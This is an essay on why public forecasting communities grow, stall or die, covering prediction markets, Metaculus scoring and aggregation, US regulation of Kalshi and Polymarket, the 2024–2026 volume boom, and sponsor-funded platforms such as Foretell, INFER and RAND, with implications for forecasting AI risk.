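# Why public forecasting communities grow, stall or die, and what follows for AI risk forecasting

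## Forecasting sites and what became of them

Public forecasting communities are groups of people who put probabilities on future events, usually through a website, and learn how accurate they were once the outcomes are known. Their questions range from elections and unemployment to the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. The modern kind dates from 1988, when three economists at the University of Iowa opened a small market on that year's US presidential election. Dozens of sites have followed, and most have closed, shrunk or come to depend on a single funder. This is a problem for forecasting AI risk, because some questions about AI may take ten years or more to answer and many forecasting sites close sooner than that.

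### Four kinds of forecasting community

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The Iowa Electronic Markets still run, and the prospectus for their *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* (2025) describes three contracts. One pays $1 if the Republicans hold more than 220 seats after the election, one if they hold 218 to 220, and one if they hold 217 or fewer. The other two pay nothing. If the last contract sells for 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each one, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% sells. People read the price at which buying and selling balance as a probability.

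The Iowa market lets traders put in between $5 and $500 of their own money. Other markets use play money that can't be cashed out. Both kinds need people on each side of a trade. Ken Kittlitz, a co-founder of the Foresight Exchange, an early play-money market, told Midas Oracle, the blog that published the *Prediction Markets Timeline*, that trading on the exchange was often thin, and that the gap between buying and selling prices can be enormous when trading is thin.

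On a forecasting platform, people enter probabilities directly instead of trading. The site combines the forecasts and scores each person once the outcome is known. The best known is Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started in 2015. A platform can work with fewer people than a market because a forecast counts even if nobody disagrees with it.

A tournament is a contest with a fixed set of questions, a closing date and usually prizes. The tournament that did most for the field began in 2011, when IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence services, had several university-led teams compete to forecast world events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won, and its most accurate members became known as superforecasters. They are one example of pro forecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy whom an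 organisation selects and often pays. The following sections use "sponsor" for an agency, foundation or firm that, like IARPA, pays for forecasting without making forecasts itself.

An expert panel is a recruited and usually paid group that answers the same or similar questions in successive rounds. It has no open sign-up and doesn't need to attract the public, but it does need continued funding. The kinds overlap. Metaculus, for example, hosts tournaments with outside partners, divides the prize money by accuracy, and hires professional forecasters for some projects.

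### One question, from draft to score

In 2021 Metaculus users made forecasts on the question "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" The site has since changed its rules, but the current ones are the easiest to follow.

Staff write many of the questions, and any user with an account may propose others, which moderators review and edit. The important part of a question is its resolution criteria, the written terms that define what counts as Yes or No. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract and warns that good ones are harder to write for questions about the more distant future.

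People then forecast by moving a slider to a probability, which they can change until the question closes. The site hides the crowd's forecast at first so that early entries do not anchor everyone else. By default, it withdraws a forecast that its owner has not renewed within a tenth of the question's lifetime. Some accounts belong to AI forecasters, which are language models that produce probabilities, usually with search tools and a set procedure. Metaculus excludes them from the crowd's forecast by default.

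That figure is the aggregate, a single forecast that combines many. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest, and gives forecast n a weight of e^(√n − √N). In effect, about √N people must revise their forecasts before the aggregate moves much, or roughly ten people if a hundred have forecast.

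In the site's own worked example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the aggregate, a simple median, is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the aggregate falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind and nothing has happened in the world. One departure hardly matters on a question with hundreds of forecasters, but on a neglected one the aggregate can drift merely because people leave.

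Only an administrator can then resolve the question, which means ruling on how it turned out. The unemployment question resolved No, because the rate fell below 5% before the deadline. An administrator can also rule a question "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, as when Metaculus could not establish how many Russian troops had entered Kyiv in early 2022. "Annulled" means that the facts are clear but the question was flawed. For example, a question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition was annulled because its text did not define ignition. Nobody gets a score in either case.

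Last comes the score. For a yes/no question the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the three forecasters above had been answering the unemployment question, o would be 0, so Alex would score 0.8² = 0.64, Bailey 0.36 and Cedar 0.04. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

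The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose you believe the chance is q and report p. Your expected score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). You can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Reporting anything other than q therefore worsens your expected score, though you might still do it if you care about, say, finishing first rather than your average score.

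Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its crowd on questions that resolved in 2021, about what a forecaster would get by always giving 67% to the outcome that occurred. A more elaborate aggregate, which gave extra weight to users with good records, scored 0.107, and the site dropped it in November 2024. Scores from different sites cannot be compared directly, because easy questions produce lower (better) scores for everybody.

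Accuracy also differs from calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The readme of Bellroy's *PredictionBook*, a site where people logged their own predictions, explains that about 60% of the things you are 60% sure of should happen. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days has perfect calibration but a mediocre Brier score of 0.21.

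### Nineteen sites

Two chronologies cover most of the early history, one at Midas Oracle for foundings and Orpheus Lummis's *Timeline of prediction markets* for closures. They sometimes disagree with other records. For instance, Lummis dates Intrade's start to 2000, while most accounts give 1999.

| Site | Founded | Kind | Who paid | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | 1988 | Prediction market, small real stakes | University of Iowa, traders | Open |
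| Foresight Exchange | 1994 | Prediction market, play money | Alberta Research Council, then volunteers | Running in the late 2000s; fate since then unclear |
| Intrade | 1999 | Prediction market, real money | Owners, traders | Stopped trading in March 2013 |
| NewsFutures | 2000 | Prediction market, play money | Owners, corporate clients | Became a consultancy in 2010, later Hypermind |
| Inkling | 2006 | Prediction market, play money | Owners, corporate clients | Faded |
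| Hubdub | 2008 | Prediction market, play money | Venture capital | Closed |
| iPredict | 2008 | Prediction market, real money | Victoria University of Wellington, traders | Closed in 2016 |
| PredictionBook | By 2009 | Forecasting platform for personal records | TrikeApps, then Bellroy | Code archived in January 2024 |
| SciCast | 2014 | Prediction market, play money | IARPA | Suspended in 2015 |
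| PredictIt | 2014 | Prediction market, capped real stakes | Victoria University of Wellington, Aristotle, traders | Open |
| Microsoft Prediction Lab | 2014 | Polls and prediction games | Microsoft | Phased out in 2016 |
| Good Judgment Open | 2015 | Forecasting platform | Good Judgment | Open in 2022; no closure known |
| Metaculus | 2015 | Forecasting platform, tournaments | Grants, partners | Open |
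| Augur | 2018 | Prediction market, cryptocurrency | Sale of its own token | Faded; attempting a restart |
| Kalshi | 2018, trading from 2021 | Prediction market, real money | Venture capital, traders | Open and growing |
| Foretell, then INFER, then RAND | 2020 | Forecasting platform | Georgetown University, Open Philanthropy, RAND | Closed; read-only archive |
| Polymarket | 2020 | Prediction market, cryptocurrency | Venture capital, traders | Open and growing |
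| Facebook's Forecast | 2020 | Prediction market, play money | Facebook | Closed in October 2021 |
| Manifold | 2022 | Prediction market, play money | A blog's grant programme, investors | Open |

Real-money markets now dominate among the largest forecasting sites. According to Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026), the parent of one of the largest US stock exchanges has invested $2 billion in a single prediction market company. Outcomes for smaller sites are more varied than the labels "open" and "closed" suggest.

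A forecasting community sometimes continues under a new name and owner. The RAND Forecasting Initiative began as Foretell at Georgetown, then moved to the University of Maryland as INFER before RAND (2024) took it over. The platform lasted more than four years in total, but only a short time under each owner. By contrast, NewsFutures survived as a company by switching from the public to corporate clients.

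PredictionBook shut down because of a maintenance problem, though it still had users and no regulator had objected to it. In a public thread under adam-binks's *Notice of related project* (2023), the head of the team that maintained it explained that Bellroy, which supplied the programmers, was moving away from the software the site ran on, and that within a year or so nobody on the team would know how to keep it secure. The team pointed people to a newer site, Fatebook, and archived the code six months later.

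Facebook's Forecast app had advantages that PredictionBook lacked, but it lasted only sixteen months. According to Quartz's *Facebook is shutting down its experimental app Forecast*, it ran only on Apple devices, and many reviewers could not tell whether it was meant for accurate prediction or for chatting about the news. The project's leader had left for a startup half a year before the app closed.

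### Measuring growth, stall and death

Sites often publish running totals, which are nearly useless for judging how well a site is doing because they can only go up. In September 2022 Metaculus celebrated its millionth prediction, on more than 6,000 questions. The average of under 170 predictions per question is helpful, but it doesn't show whether the site was more active in the last year than in the one before.

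Four counts do better, taken monthly and set against the same month a year earlier, since an election can swell any one month:

- active forecasters, the people who made or renewed at least one forecast that month;
- forecasts per open question;
- new questions opened;
- unresolved questions, meaning those whose resolution date has passed without a ruling.

A site is growing if it has more active forecasters than a year ago and at least as many forecasts per question. It has stalled if its number of active forecasters has held level or fallen for a year, or if it opens questions faster than people answer them. It is dead once it takes no new questions or forecasts, even if its old pages stay online. Unresolved questions are often the earliest warning sign, because someone must do the dull work of settling them after interest has gone.

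Two further measures help explain why these change. Retention is the share of one month's active users who are still active the next month. Core forecasters are the small group who make most of the forecasts, comments and questions. Losing a handful of them can harm a site more than losing half its casual visitors.

RAND counted 32,565 forecasts and 124 questions for 2024 on its forecasting platform, which has since closed. The archive lists 3,433 forecasters over the platform's whole life and 409 published questions, 298 of them scored. More than a quarter of the questions were therefore never scored, but the totals don't separate those RAND voided from those cut short by the shutdown. They also omit the number of people active in any month, which would be the most useful figure.

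None of these counts measures usefulness. Kittlitz's exchange banned bets on sport because its founders wanted claims about science and technology, not a couple of dozen "tonight's game" markets a day. Sport draws crowds elsewhere, so allowing it would probably have made the site busier but less useful for forecasting science and technology. A founder of the first Iowa market recalls in the Midas Oracle chronology that it had fewer than 200 traders and less than $5,000 in it. University of Iowa faculty still run its successor for teaching and research. The useful site for AI risk may well be small, as long as the right people keep answering the right questions and somebody reads the forecasts.

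### The sites nobody remembers

Any table like this one leaves out the failures that left no trace. *List of previous prediction market projects* (2018) was an attempt to collect failed projects, but it was published unfinished, with a request for readers' help, above all with when and why each had shut down. Old pages mention many sites that are now forgotten. *Idea Futures*, a web page by the economist Robin Hanson, whose proposals inspired the Foresight Exchange, mentions an Invisible Hand Electronic Market and a site called NewsBet as recent arrivals. The Escapist mentioned itsdEx, a market in internet domain names, alongside the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films and film stars that was then ten years old and had nearly 625,000 active players.

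The gap makes the survival rate look too high. It also favours explanations that involve regulators and funders, because those closures leave better records. A site that a regulator shuts leaves court papers and news reports, and one that loses a government grant leaves a final report, but a site that nobody visited leaves an expired domain. The sections that follow have to allow for this bias.

People in the field have argued for years about why forecasting sites struggle. Prediction markets' lack of success is usually blamed on government restrictions on betting. In 2017 Scott Alexander pointed out in *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?*, on Slate Star Codex, that this could not explain the lack of interest in platforms such as Metaculus, where nobody bets. Aguirre replied that Metaculus was running on perhaps a fiftieth of what Tetlock had spent from IARPA, and that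 most decision-makers have little use for being told that something has a 70% chance of happening.

Three explanations are worth testing. The first is that forecasting sites stay small because regulators forbid the profitable versions, or because too few people want forecasts enough to pay for them. The second is that sites last as long as an outside funder keeps paying and close when the funder's priorities change, however good the forecasts are. The third is that a site's survival depends on whether it keeps replacing the few volunteers who do most of the forecasting and write and settle most of the questions.

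## Whether law or weak demand held prediction markets back

The legal explanation is mostly about the United States. Several of the best-known markets depended on American traders, and for about thirty years US regulators either capped real-money markets or drove them away. The rival explanation is that most questions worth forecasting don't interest the people who like to trade. Either could account for the record up to 2024. The United States has since relaxed its rules, and the two explanations predicted very different results from that change.

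### What the law prevented

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, also has authority over contracts on future events. In 1992 its staff sent the Iowa Electronic Markets a no-action letter, a written assurance that they would not recommend enforcement as long as the market kept to agreed terms, including the $500 limit on each trader. By 2008 no other prediction market had such a letter.

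That year twenty-two scholars, including five past or future winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, called for looser rules in *Science*. Eight states banned internet gambling and a 2006 federal law restricted it, so anyone who opened a prediction market had to worry about rules written for online casinos. The scholars wanted the CFTC to protect small non-profit markets run by universities and government agencies, and markets that firms ran for their own staff. Traders would deposit perhaps $2,000 a year at most. Morrow recounts in *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets* that the scholars did not expect this protection to cover sport.

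Intrade, a Dublin exchange popular with Americans, had no no-action letter from the CFTC. The CFTC sued it in November 2012 for selling unregistered options to US customers. Intrade told those customers to close their accounts, and four months later it stopped all trading. The law explains only part of the shutdown, because Intrade also said it was looking into financial irregularities, and its auditors had questioned poorly documented payments to its late founder.

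The CFTC did give PredictIt a letter in 2014, allowing 5,000 traders per contract and $850 per trader on each one. In August 2022 it withdrew the letter and told the market to close by the following February, but traders and others sued, and a federal appeals court stopped the closure. Limits like the $850 cap also reduce the reward for being right. A trader who knows that a 50-cent contract is really worth 60 cents can buy 1,700 of them for $850. The expected gain is $170 before fees, which is too little to justify a week of a professional's research.

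Kalshi registered with the CFTC as a full exchange before it opened in 2021. Registered exchanges may list event contracts unless they involve war, terrorism, assassination, illegal activity, gaming or something similar that the commission considers contrary to the public interest. In 2023 the CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress because it decided they amounted to gaming. Robin Hanson had written to the commission in support of Kalshi, arguing that the social benefits of such markets were plausibly much larger than any harm. Kalshi sued and won in a federal district court in September 2024. An appeals court then declined to block the contracts during the appeal, and Kalshi began legal election trading about a month before the presidential vote. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, which Kalshi's chief executive, quoted in Defector's *Prediction Markets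 Are Betting On A Grim Future*, called historic.

The law was also unclear about markets in scientific claims. In 2013 they fitted no existing legal category and no court had ruled on them, according to *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future*, an article published that year in the *Chapman Law Review*. Hanson adds, in *On Prediction Market Regulation* on Overcoming Bias, that for decades the only justification US regulators accepted for a market was that it helped people manage risk, so producing information was not enough.

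Americans bet on politics when they could. From the 1880s to the 1930s, New York was the centre of election betting, and the daily volume of bets there sometimes exceeded the stock market's, according to Naked Capitalism's *How Polling Failures, Gambling Legalization and Political Gridlock Paved the Way* (2026). Election betting faded after legal crackdowns and the arrival of scientific polling.

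### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Whitaker and Mazlish (2024), in *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, an essay in *Works in Progress*, replied that most of the missing markets were already legal. Kalshi could offer contracts on the Oscars, tornadoes and Ozempic prescriptions. In May 2024, only ten of its contracts had drawn more than $100,000, and the three most popular were on interest rates, which professionals already traded as futures. Britain had long allowed betting on elections as well as sport, but bettors there had only about £12 million in play on the US presidential election, roughly what a single cricket match attracts.

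The two writers divide traders into savers, gamblers and sharps. Savers want their money to grow. Shares can make all their holders richer because companies earn profits, but a prediction market only moves money from losers to winners, less the fees. Traders also give up the return they could earn elsewhere while they wait for a contract to pay out. If that return is 4% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today.

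Gamblers want excitement soon. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match in progress between two minor players in Naples. Even for the 2020 presidential election, 42% of the trading came in the week before the vote.

Sharps are skilled traders who want to profit from better analysis, so they need other traders to profit from. A 1% edge in a $1 billion market is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% edge in a $50 million market. In a thin market, a sharp's own orders also move the price, which shrinks the remaining profit. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, you think it is worth 60, and $100 of buying is enough to push the price to 60. You pay about 55 cents on average and get 182 contracts, so you can expect to make around $9 before fees, and you have another tax form to fill out.

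If only well-informed bettors ("sharps") are left in a market, they have reason to distrust any offer to trade, because whoever makes it probably knows something they don't. The no-trade theorem describes the extreme case, in which all traders are rational and all know it, so nobody accepts an offer. In *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) compared informed and casual bettors to sharks and minnows. He doubted that elections supply enough minnows, because any casual bettor can look up the polling averages and become nearly as well informed as a professional.

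Whitaker and Mazlish wrote that they did not expect prediction markets to expand dramatically even if every legal obstacle were removed, and that they would welcome a test of this prediction.

### The comparison with weather contracts

*Response to “Why prediction markets aren’t popular”* (2024), posted four days later on the blog My Awesome Newsletter, objected that the argument would rule out markets that exist. Weather derivatives pay out according to measured temperature or rainfall. They are zero-sum, don't attract savers and are traded mostly among professionals, yet trade is substantial. The same is true of contracts on how much share prices will swing. Those took five or six years after their launch to attract much volume, so a quiet market may just be a young one. Governments can also start markets that private exchanges would not. The US Department of Agriculture set up rainfall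 insurance for farmers, including the measurements it depends on.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a farmer buys rainfall insurance to get rid of a risk. Whitaker and Mazlish had already accepted that insurance, currency and options markets thrive because some participants will pay for protection, but argued that few people need protection against a law passing or a product launching. Those who are affected want protection against the price changes that follow, which they can already buy in ordinary financial markets.

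Later evidence supports both sides. The most-traded contracts at ForecastEx, an exchange owned by the broker Interactive Brokers, concern temperature and weather. The exchange's volume rose from 15 million to 286 million contract pairs in a single quarter, according to DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?*, a review from late August 2026. So event contracts can attract people who want to hedge risks, at least when the risk is as familiar as the weather. A market on AI accidents would need similar customers, such as insurers that would have to pay for the damage.

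### What happened when the rules eased

After its court win, Kalshi sold election contracts, and in early 2025 it added sports. Polymarket, which had shut out Americans after a $1.4 million CFTC penalty in 2022, registered a separate US exchange in late 2025 and opened it to everyone in the country in May 2026. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state regulators accuse the two companies of running unlicensed gambling, and the CFTC now sides with the companies.

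Trading on prediction markets fell after the 2024 US election before it rose. About 400,000 people used Kalshi's app on 6 November, the day after the election, and about 300,000 used Polymarket's, though some had only come to collect their winnings. By mid-June 2025 Kalshi had 27,000 to 32,000 daily users and Polymarket 5,000 to 10,000. These are an app-tracking firm's estimates, compiled in *Polymarket and Kalshi see massive drop in users* (Roberts 2025), and Kalshi confirmed its own figures. At that point, the evidence favoured Whitaker and Mazlish's argument that demand was weak.

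Then volume rose more than tenfold in under a year. All but the last of the figures below come from The Block, a news and data firm, most of them as reported in Radde (2026), *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, and Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. The last is from Shift Markets' *The Prediction Markets Brief* (2026).

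| Month | Combined volume, Kalshi and Polymarket | Main event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $0.8 billion | Presidential campaign |
| November 2024 | $4.7 billion | Presidential election |
| February 2025 | $1.7 billion | Super Bowl |
| September 2025 | Under $5 billion | Start of the American football season |
| April 2026 | About $24 billion | Basketball and baseball |
| July 2026 | $53 billion | End of the football World Cup |
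| August 2026 | $45 billion | First weeks after the World Cup |

These totals count every contract at $1, regardless of its price. Someone who pays $20 for 1,000 contracts at 2 cents each adds $1,000 to the volume, so the exchanges look larger relative to ordinary bookmakers than they are. Other counts differ widely, but all clearly show growth. DefiLlama puts July 2026 at $19 billion. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) relays a figure from the investment firm a16z crypto that would make October's volume more than twice The Block's figure for July.

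The number of traders grew too. Polymarket had a record 477,850 active traders in October 2025, before its US exchange opened, according to The Block's *Polymarket activity rebounds to new highs while Kalshi dominates in volume* (2025). Whitaker and Mazlish's prediction about the market's size was wrong.

### What people traded

Around the 2024 election, politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume and 65% of Polymarket's. Pew Research Center found that over the whole period from July 2024 to April 2026, politics was 4% of Kalshi's volume and sport was 80%, while Polymarket's volume was 39% sport and 32% politics. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) estimates that sport is roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. Kalshi's own dashboard shows sport at about half, but it leaves out parlays, which bundle several bets into one and mostly involve sport.

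*How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that trading on the 2026 US midterm elections came to $2.7 billion across both exchanges, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections. Kalshi's market on the World Cup final alone drew about $1.9 billion. Election trading fell by two-thirds even though total volume was many times higher than in 2024. Midterms always interest people less than presidential races, but the growth of the exchanges didn't make up for that.

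This also helps explain the British evidence. Britons could already bet on football legally, so they had no reason to use an event contract for it. In the United States, Kalshi contracts offered something close to sports betting to anyone over 18 in all fifty states, including those that had never legalised it. Much of the demand that the law had held back was for ordinary gambling. Scott Alexander, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that in 2021 he had not thought it plausible that a government would keep its restrictions on sports gambling and let prediction markets ignore them.

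Whitaker and Mazlish were right that gamblers like bets that settle quickly. In 2024 they contrasted Kalshi's home page, full of contracts that ran to 31 December, with betting sites that offered games in the next day or two. Kalshi has since closed that gap. Its biggest product in August 2026 was a bet on whether the price of bitcoin would rise or fall over 15 minutes, and 2,845 of these markets drew $2.57 billion in 30 days. The median sports trader on Polymarket made 69 trades in six weeks of 2026, compared with 13 for the median politics trader, according to Pew Research Center's *Sports traders tend to be more active*. Prediction markets have also attracted the losing bettors whom sharps need in order to profit. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that New York City Council investigators found disproportionate net losses among young users,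 and among individual accounts compared with institutional ones.

Betting on the 2028 presidential election does not fit the claim that gamblers won't wait. Two years before the vote, Kalshi and Polymarket had already taken about $3.1 billion on it. That total is probably somewhat inflated, since each contract counts as a dollar even when it trades at a few cents, as contracts on outsiders do. Traders can also sell long before the vote, so a distant event can provide quick bets if its price moves often enough. Daily news moves prices in presidential races, but few AI questions that resolve in the 2030s would have prices that move as often.

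### Two exchanges and a hundred others

The boom did little for smaller sites. DefiLlama tracked 116 prediction markets in late August 2026, and Kalshi and Polymarket together had 94.7% of the volume. Traders get the best prices where most other traders already are, and each one who joins improves prices there for the next.

The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart* reports that two startups announced their closures within 90 minutes of each other that August. One of them, Fireplace, had built a trading screen for Polymarket and charged users 1% in addition to Polymarket's own fees. Six months after Fireplace launched, Kalshi released a similar tool for free. Fireplace gave no reason for closing, but it had raised $1.5 million, compared with almost $2.7 billion for Kalshi.

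Trepa's failure is more interesting for anyone who runs a forecasting platform, because it paid people for how close their numerical guesses came to the outcome. This required a crowd guessing at the same time, so it opened for one hour a day and ran 60-second rounds on the price of bitcoin. Users gradually left, and those who had been there longer left faster. Adding hours or subjects would have split an already small crowd. The founders also blamed national restrictions, which had removed much of their audience before they started, so the law still mattered to a small entrant after it had stopped mattering much to Kalshi.

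### How much is on science, policy or AI

DefiLlama categorized $17.84 billion of trading on the two exchanges over the 30 days to the end of August 2026. Sport made up 52.3% and cryptocurrency prices 24.6%. Most of the rest was bundled bets and video-game contests.

| Subject | Volume over 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates and the economy | $355 million | 2.0% |
| Politics | $217 million | 1.2% |
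| Geopolitics | $165 million | 0.9% |
| Science and technology | $149 million | 0.8% |

DefiLlama gives no separate figure for AI. If most AI contracts come under science and technology, AI accounts for less than 1% of trading. The whole science and technology category draws about a seventeenth as much money as Kalshi's 15-minute bitcoin bets.

The sums are not trivial, though. In May 2024 Kalshi's leading science contract, on whether anyone would confirm a room-temperature superconductor, had drawn hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough to make it one of the most popular on the site. A category that trades $149 million in a month is far larger, even if that figure is a generous count. Eric Zitzewitz, one of the 2008 group, told Morrow that the "fun" markets bring in customers and attention for the more interesting ones. Alexander sees a similar gain in the busy markets that now exist on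 important world events.

Others from that group are unhappy with the bargain. Justin Wolfers told Morrow that none of them had hoped for this future, and thought there was still a reasonable case for shutting the markets down if the only alternative was unrestricted gambling. Richard Hanania, a writer who used to expect a great deal from prediction markets, argued in 2026 that their growth had disproved Whitaker and Mazlish's main thesis but confirmed their larger points. People turned out to enjoy betting on many things besides sport, but they still bet little on fundamental questions.

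I would put the division slightly differently.

The law did hold back a lot of trading, and the 2008 appeal was right that clearer rules would let exchanges grow. But most of the trading that followed was in the one subject its signatories had expected to leave out. The weak demand explanation underestimated the size of the market, but it still fits most of the questions an AI risk forecaster would ask. Those questions resolve slowly, interest few people, and give hardly anyone a loss to insure against.

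Whitaker and Mazlish thought the only remedy for questions like these was a subsidy, money added to a market so that accurate traders have something to win. They doubted that many people would pay for one, because anyone can read the public prices without contributing. A subsidy also has to reward a whole crowd, whereas a consultant charges one fee and gives reasons along with the number. They added that few decisions change when a probability moves from 60% to 63%. Gelman was more sympathetic to subsidies, since a good public forecast benefits people who never trade, and governments and foundations already fund many things for that reason. The growth of prediction markets since 2024 is little evidence for either view, because it came from gamblers and venture capital.

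## Sponsors and the end of their support

Kalshi and Polymarket can run on trading fees and investors' money. Forecasting platforms without trading have no such fees to collect, so they usually depend on a sponsor. If sponsors determine which platforms last, platforms should close when a grant or contract runs out, however accurate their forecasts, and the survivors should be those that found another source of funding.

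### One platform under three owners

In June 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened a platform called Foretell. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) presented it as a pilot project, and a policy brief that October, CSET's *Future Indices*, explained how it was meant to work. The brief describes three ways technology and security might develop by 2025, depending partly on tensions between the United States and China. The crowd forecast near-term trends that the researchers linked to these scenarios, so forecasters could learn fairly soon whether they were right about a trend, even though the scenario was years away.

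The platform changed hands twice. Cultivate Labs, a company that sells forecasting software, built and operated it.

| Name | Period | Run by | Known funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foretell | June 2020 to January 2022 | CSET, Georgetown University | CSET |
| INFER | January 2022 to February 2024 | Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, University of Maryland | Open Philanthropy |
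| INFER, then RAND Forecasting Initiative | February 2024 until some time after May 2025 | RAND | RAND, which named no outside funder |

Open Philanthropy, which funded INFER, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It had also paid for much of CSET's founding. The Maryland laboratory is one of the university centres that the US Defense Department funds. According to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*, the laboratory's September 2021 grant was $7,993,780 over two years for two platforms, or about $4 million a year.

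The laboratory's chief scientist, Russell (2022), told Foretell's users in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that government policymakers would define the questions and that the results would directly support policy guidance and resource decisions. INFER moved to RAND a little over two years later, about when a two-year grant would have run out. RAND called the Open Philanthropy money "seed funding", which normally means someone else is expected to pay later.

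RAND relaunched the platform under its own name in September 2024. In a May 2025 brochure, it still aimed to make the platform the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The platform has since closed. RAND gave no reason in its closing notice and has published none since.

The platform appears to have been actively used. Its 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons, or about 490 for each of its 409 questions. That is nearly three times the average on Metaculus when it passed its millionth prediction. Forecasters also wrote 183,752 explanations, roughly nine for every ten forecasts.

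The two counts suggest that the community had stopped growing quickly. Russell counted more than 2,000 forecasters in January 2022, after only nineteen months of Foretell. If both counts use the same definition, at most 1,400 or so joined over the next three years or more, when the programme had far more money and an official audience. So a sponsor's loss of interest may not fully explain the platform's closure. RAND may have seen that the crowd was no longer growing quickly and decided against paying for it, though it hasn't said so.

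### Who used the forecasts

In its early months, INFER asked forecasters what a ton of aluminium would cost in June 2022 and whether the Serb part of Bosnia would secede within a year. Adam Siegel, who runs Cultivate Labs, said in Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* that every question was a high priority for somebody in government. INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among those it supported.

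The public site was supposed to be only one part of the programme. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) described separate platforms for people inside the government, but when RAND took over in 2024, it described classified government sites as something the programme had hoped to add. Those sites would have been the most likely route to a government budget, because officials could have used them to ask about matters they couldn't discuss in public.

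RAND's review of 2024 gives the fullest account of policy use. One RAND team used the crowd's forecasts to study how Russian propaganda might affect the 2025 German elections. Another asked about China's ability to make the lithography machines that print advanced computer chips, and planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts. An unnamed US government client wanted forecasts on several possible conflicts and economic crises. Researchers working on African security intended to cite forecasts in later publications, and questions about engineered pandemics were due in 2025.

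Nearly all of this describes what the forecasts would do later. RAND did not name a decision that the forecasts had changed. Some uses may have been confidential, and RAND had run the platform for less than a year. But the platform was four and a half years old by then, and three institutions had promised that it would inform policy.

RAND remained interested in forecasting itself. In 2026 it published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, in which Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro argue that forecasting should supplement intelligence analysts' established methods, such as scenario planning, rather than replace them. That calls for training analysts, which does not require a public crowd.

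### Google could always afford it

Google has had two internal prediction markets, and a shortage of company money never threatened either one. The first, Prophit, ran from 2005 to 2007. Employees bet a play currency called Goobles on whether projects would finish on time, how many people would use Gmail and who would win the World Series. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, about 1,500 of them made 80,000 trades in two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the market wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it.

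A group of employees started the second market, Gleangen, early in the pandemic. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) wrote in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that a small team built it in less than a year, and that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. They called its forecasts on the first 200 yes/no questions fairly accurate. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives paid much attention to the market. Employees most often used it to guess when they would have to return to the office.

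Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had explained part of the problem with Prophit. Managers most wanted forecasts about secrets, such as whether an acquisition would go through. Under US securities law, anyone who saw the market's price on an acquisition would hold inside information. The questions Google could safely show thousands of employees were therefore rarely the ones its executives needed answered.

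Gleangen has lasted longer than Prophit. Dan Schwarz, who created it, has left Google, but he still called it the company's current market in a 2026 essay in Asterisk. A market can survive its founder's departure and its managers' indifference if it costs its owner very little. INFER cost around $4 million a year, so similar tolerance was unlikely.

### The Forecasting Fund closes

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Around that time, its Forecasting Fund invited proposals for AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason. The fund planned to give out $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting between six months and two years. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding the fund down. It would still assess the proposals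 but expected to fund fewer projects.

The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It has not explained the closure in either notice. The call for proposals included a prediction that AI forecasters would soon match or beat the best humans at much lower cost. That might be a reason to stop supporting human crowds, but it can't fully explain the closure, because the call was for AI forecasters.

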